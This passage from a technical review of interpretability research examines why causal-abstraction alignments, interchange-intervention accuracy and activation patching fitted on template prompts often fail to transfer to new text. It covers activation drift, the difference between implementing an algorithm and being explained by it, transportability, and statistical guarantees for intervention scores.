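The reason for the poor fit is unclear. Linear probes read the incoming carry from the last token of the prompt with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Yet replacing the full activations of eight tokens in layer 27 never produced the expected answer in 64 attempts. Dalton suggests that the carry may be spread over several places or stored non-linearly, but adds that the search may have used the wrong sites, optimised poorly or assumed a variable that the model doesn't have. Poor optimisation is a serious possibility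 because the rotation had 16.8 million entries and only 1,024 training pairs.

A transfer result therefore needs to be reported with the score on the original prompts and the score that a site with no influence would get on each set. Suppose half of the original swaps should change the answer, and all of the new ones should. If an alignment succeeds on half of the answer-changing swaps in both sets and always leaves the answer unchanged on the rest, IIA falls from 75% to 50% even though the alignment works equally well on both sets.

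### Telling the causes apart

If the alignment did fit its original prompts, its failure on new ones has several possible causes.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The network fails the task itself | Run the new prompts without swaps | Accuracy is low |
| The alignment overfitted its prompts | Fit one alignment to both sets together | It works on held-out pairs from both |
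| The variable is in another subspace | Refit at the same site, separately and jointly | Separate fits work, the joint fit doesn't |
| The variable is at another layer or token | Refit at other sites | Only another site works |
| The network uses another algorithm | Test a rival high-level model where the predictions differ | The rival predicts the outputs better |
| The swap creates unnatural activations | Refit with a penalty for unnatural activations | Transfer improves |

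Accuracy is the easiest thing to check, and checking it ruled out the simplest explanation for Gemma's failed swaps on digit-labelled questions. If accuracy is low, researchers can drop the prompts the network gets wrong, but their conclusion then covers only the prompts that remain.

Overfitting and a change of subspace are easy to confuse, because in both cases the frozen alignment fails and a refitted one works. Kumon and Yanaka's result on grammatical constructions doesn't establish which of the two occurred. A joint fit can help to distinguish them if the joint subspace is no larger than the original, since a larger one could contain two separate subspaces. Full-vector patching can't distinguish them, as the belief stories showed.

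A variable can seem absent when researchers look for it at the wrong site. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) edited the activations at the end of a prompt to change which program a model would write. This worked in four models but largely failed in Mistral-Small-3.2. They had chosen most of the successful models because those models store the necessary information at the end of the prompt, and they concluded that Mistral might hold similar representations elsewhere. Although they compared models, a failed transfer between two kinds of text in one model could also mean that the variable is at a different site.

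To show that the network uses another algorithm, researchers need a rival algorithm that succeeds on the new inputs. A failed refit is weak evidence, partly because the search may have missed something. The test itself can also miss causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that this can happen when several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. Suppose two sites hold the variable on the new text, and either one is enough for the right answer. Swapping only one leaves the answer unchanged, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone. Swapping both together would reveal their effect.

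Even a change in the size of an effect is hard to interpret. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measured effect of patching a component includes interactions as well as the effect through that component. A subspace could therefore have the same function on new text but appear weaker because the rest of the network is in a different state.

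### Activations the network never has

The drift away from natural activations that Grant and colleagues found in Alpaca is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. A swap that takes the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough swaps, this happens for nearly every shape the natural activations might fill, except a box with sides parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured drift in two common methods other than Boundless DAS.

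Some of this drift is harmless. If the later layers don't respond to the direction in which the activations moved, the drift doesn't change the output. The drift is harmful when the unnatural state activates a part of the network that is normally inactive.

One of their examples is a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Three hidden units feed the decision, and a positive total means A. The third unit is zero on every natural input. To turn a B into an A, the researchers add the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers A, as intended. But the first two units are zero, and the whole total comes from the unit that should be silent:

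third unit = max(0, 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5) = 0.5

The researchers then add a third possible answer, C, and a signal that represents the context. The altered run still gives A when the signal is 0.5 but gives C when it is 0.9, although a signal that large never produces C on a natural input.

If a researcher's template happened to keep the signal low, the intervention would succeed on the template and then fail on other text. Neither the success nor the failure would be good evidence about how the network normally distinguishes A from B.

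To reduce drift, Grant and colleagues propose the penalty they also tried on Alpaca. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of this penalty alone reduced the drift from 0.032 to 0.007 on their distance measure, with IIA above 99% in both cases. The resulting alignments also did better on groups of classes they had not been fitted to. If a penalty like this restored transfer in a language model, drift would be a likely cause of the original failure. If it didn't, drift could still be the cause, since the researchers warn that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that every hidden pathway is inactive.

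### Artefacts, limited claims or different mechanisms

People who agree about the cause of one failure can still disagree about what such failures mean for the method.

Sceptics can argue that a failed transfer shows the original alignment was an artefact. They can cite the perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues got in untrained networks, and the apparently artificial pathway in GPT-2's MLP. There is no reason for such an alignment to hold on new text, so a sceptic would predict the failure.

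Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, give this view some support. They note that even a perfect IIA does not certify an abstraction, because IIA depends only on the output and intermediate variables may still behave wrongly. They compared over thirty measures on ten simulated systems, using agreed explanations and deliberately broken versions of them. Only causal measures reliably separated the valid explanations from the broken ones, and only if they included interventions on the parts that the explanation leaves out. This matters for transfer because a part that does nothing on a template may become active on other text. Their own measure passed all the tests, but they built every alignment by hand and so did not test it on alignments found by a search.

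The sceptical account does not easily explain the alignments that did transfer, such as the one for Alpaca's lower limit. Steele and colleagues make this argument for their own work on beliefs and other contexts. Their subspaces are linear, which excludes the most flexible alignments, and they also control kinds of context absent from their training data, which an overfitted direction should not do. This is good evidence against overfitting, but it does not rule out every kind of artefact, because the suspicious direction in GPT-2's MLP also kept its effect on a new template.

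Others can keep the method and fault researchers for leaving out the conditions under which their claims hold. An account of how Gemma retrieves names from the ends of a list can be correct even if it fails for names in the middle, just as a measurement of water's boiling point at sea level can be correct even though water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.

This is reasonable, but conditions can also make a bad explanation look correct. In the puzzle above, adding "when x₁ = x₂" makes every prediction correct but still leaves x₂ as the supposed cause. A condition is also of little use unless people can tell whether an input meets it before running a swap, which is why *Bucketing the Good Apples* trains classifiers to sort new inputs. The condition "prompts made from this template" is easy to check, but it covers almost none of the text a language model processes in ordinary use.

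A failed transfer might also show that the network uses different mechanisms on different text. Training a language model rewards good predictions, however many mechanisms produce them. Llama-3-70B seems to use different subspaces on CausalToM and BigToM for pointers with the same role, and language models rely on different cues at the ends of a list than in the middle. If this is typical, it doesn't make sense to look for one alignment that covers all text.

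The claim that a model uses a different mechanism on new inputs needs positive evidence from those inputs, such as a refitted alignment or a rival algorithm that works on held-out pairs. Otherwise, any failed transfer could be taken as evidence of a different mechanism. Dalton's carry results would then count as the discovery of an unknown way of adding, when they may just reflect a poor search.

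### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard distinguish whether a network implements an algorithm from whether the algorithm explains what the network does. People in these disputes tend to merge the two questions.

On a very permissive view of implementation, a network implements an algorithm if every intervention has the predicted result under some re-description of the network's activations, however contrived. People who hold this view accept that nearly every network then implements nearly every algorithm that solves its task. Philosophers have worried about this kind of result since Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that loose definitions make it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation.

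Suppose, for example, that a circuit for the hierarchical equality task computes whether the first pair is equal and, separately, the final answer, but never computes whether the second pair is equal. The final answer is True exactly when the two equalities match, so the missing value can be worked out from the other two. Under a suitable re-description, the circuit therefore implements the usual algorithm with both equalities. But changing the first equality while holding the second fixed is awkward, because it also requires replacing the rule for the final answer. Many people would deny that this circuit "really" runs the usual algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think these people are rejecting a bad explanation.

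A good explanation has to do more, in their view, because researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to predict the rest. Researchers may also want to predict how the system will behave after further training, and they often have only a vague description of the task. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If the child compares relations in general, the child should also succeed with up and down arrows. They conclude that if the child fails with arrows, the child's internal state represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

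On this account, a failed transfer narrows what a variable represents, and the earlier success still counts. This account fits studies in which an alignment clearly worked on its own template. But the variable's meaning can be narrowed again after every failure. A variable that means "equal, for shapes and faces, when the question is short" will still fit the data, but with enough such conditions it explains very little.

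Geiger, Harding and Icard expect an algorithm to predict new behaviour when the alignment uses parts that are "native to how the system works", but they offer no independent way to recognise such parts. If researchers can identify native parts only by seeing which alignments transfer, they can't use the condition to predict transfer. Linearity and the tendency of networks to learn compact solutions are possible guides, but Geiger et al. allow that the right restriction may differ between systems and tasks.

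### Predicting which claims will carry over

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues try to make failures predictable. They ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating, which interventions their claim covers, and which rival explanations the evidence cannot tell apart.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three levels of causal evidence. For a model's refusals of harmful requests, evidence at the lowest level shows whether some activations correlate with refusal. Evidence at the middle level shows whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. Evidence at the highest level shows whether a particular change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that it answered. Patching experiments provide evidence at the middle level. They show that an intervention works on average over the tested prompts, but not that it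 acts on the only mechanism or that it will work on new prompts.

The variation in an experiment's inputs also limits what it can establish. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, nobody can separate them in a model's activations. The puzzle about x₁ and x₂ has the same structure. Before running a frozen-alignment test, a researcher could list the features that always occur together in a template and predict that the alignment will fail on text where those features occur separately.

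Joshi and colleagues look for a more general theory in *transportability*, the study of when a causal effect measured in one setting holds in another. They hope it could predict which prompts an edit to a model should extend to. This is still a research proposal, with no worked example on a language model. Applying it would require knowing how two kinds of text differ and which parts of the network the difference affects, and no one knows this for templates and news reports.

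They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged the strength of a claim partly by verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely. They acknowledge that the result is therefore better evidence of unclear writing than of mistaken findings.

An online essay, *your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, gives a reason to doubt that more formal causal inference will settle these disputes. The same data fit many causal models, and any assumptions that narrow the choice are a matter of judgement. The essay recommends that researchers share those judgements openly, including how they labelled their data. In template studies, much of that judgement goes into the template, because researchers choose a variable, such as the order of the names, and then write sentences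 in which it always has a value.

Some researchers would skip the theory and judge interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail on the real one. A pragmatist could answer that a frozen-alignment test on the real text directly measures whether an explanation transfers. That is true where labelled pairs from the real text exist, but researchers turned to templates because they lacked such pairs.

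### Averaging over phrasings

As a simple remedy, Christensen and colleagues show the model a description of a program, then block its access to the description while it writes, so it has to rely on what it has stored at the end of the prompt. To make it write a program that multiplies a number's digits instead of adding them, they take the average difference in activations between those two tasks in other programming languages and add it to the stored activations.

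In the main experiments, the prompts used to compute the difference described each task in the same words as the prompt it was applied to. The researchers then repeated the experiments with paraphrases, including some not used to compute the difference. The edits mostly still worked, but less often. Their success rate fell most when the difference came from a single programming language, and averaging over several phrasings seemed to reduce the drop. The researchers suggest that averaging cancels out what is peculiar to each phrasing.

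A harder test changed the function, the programming language and the wording at once. The edit added an operation, such as doubling the result, that the researchers had estimated from other tasks.

| Model | Correct programs, out of 160 |
|---|---|
| RWKV-7 13B | 111 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 71 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48 |

Averaging did better than a single example in every model, and control edits never produced the right program. In 48 of RWKV's 49 failures, the program contained the added operation but used it incorrectly. A score that counts only correct programs would not distinguish these failures from edits that did nothing. Reading the incorrect outputs is therefore an easy way to learn why a transfer failed, and IIA also discards that information.

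Averaging can also remove information that matters. The researchers invented a function that adds up a number's digits and then adds the number of digits. In Gemma-4-31B, activations from single examples produced the right program in 42 of 50 cases. The averaged activations produced a plain digit sum in all ten cases, losing the new step. Averaging is also not always enough, as Zhou's results on paragraphs showed.

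These experiments add a fixed direction and don't test an alignment. The nearest equivalent for DAS would be to train on many phrasings and hold some out for the final evaluation.

### Guarantees and the inputs they cover

Statistics can put limits on the error in a score. With a simple bound, a researcher who wants to know an average IIA to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, needs

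log(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738 swaps

if the number is fixed in advance. Asiaee adapts such bounds to the way people really work, which is to watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing. On the Mary-and-John task, restoring 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small recovered at least 95% of the model's normal preference on average, and 357 runs were enough to certify this.

The guarantee covers only the sentences and interventions that the researcher declared. Asiaee shows how much this matters by comparing a classifier of handwritten digits with a compressed version that keeps 256 of its 512 hidden units. If each unit has a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agree 98.4% of the time, and a claim of at least 95% agreement passes. If the chance is 50%, they agree only 55.9% of the time, even though the images and the proposed explanation are the same. Asiaee states that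 the method addresses how accurately researchers estimate a score, not whether the abstraction captures the right causal structure.

Khanzadeh and colleagues offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on random sampling. They start with a set of candidate explanations that all fit the observations, then repeatedly choose an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, run it on the real system, and discard the candidates that were wrong. They stop when no intervention within a chosen distance of the original input can separate the remaining candidates. If the true explanation was in the original set, every remaining candidate correctly predicts the result of every permitted intervention within that distance. On their image classifiers, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image.

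The guarantee can fail without warning if the true explanation is not in the set of candidates. This happened when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. Twenty extra randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of the invalid certificates. For a language model, researchers would have to include the true algorithm among the candidates, and they may not have thought of it. They would also have to allow large enough changes to a template to reach the text they care about, and a news report differs from a template in nearly every word.
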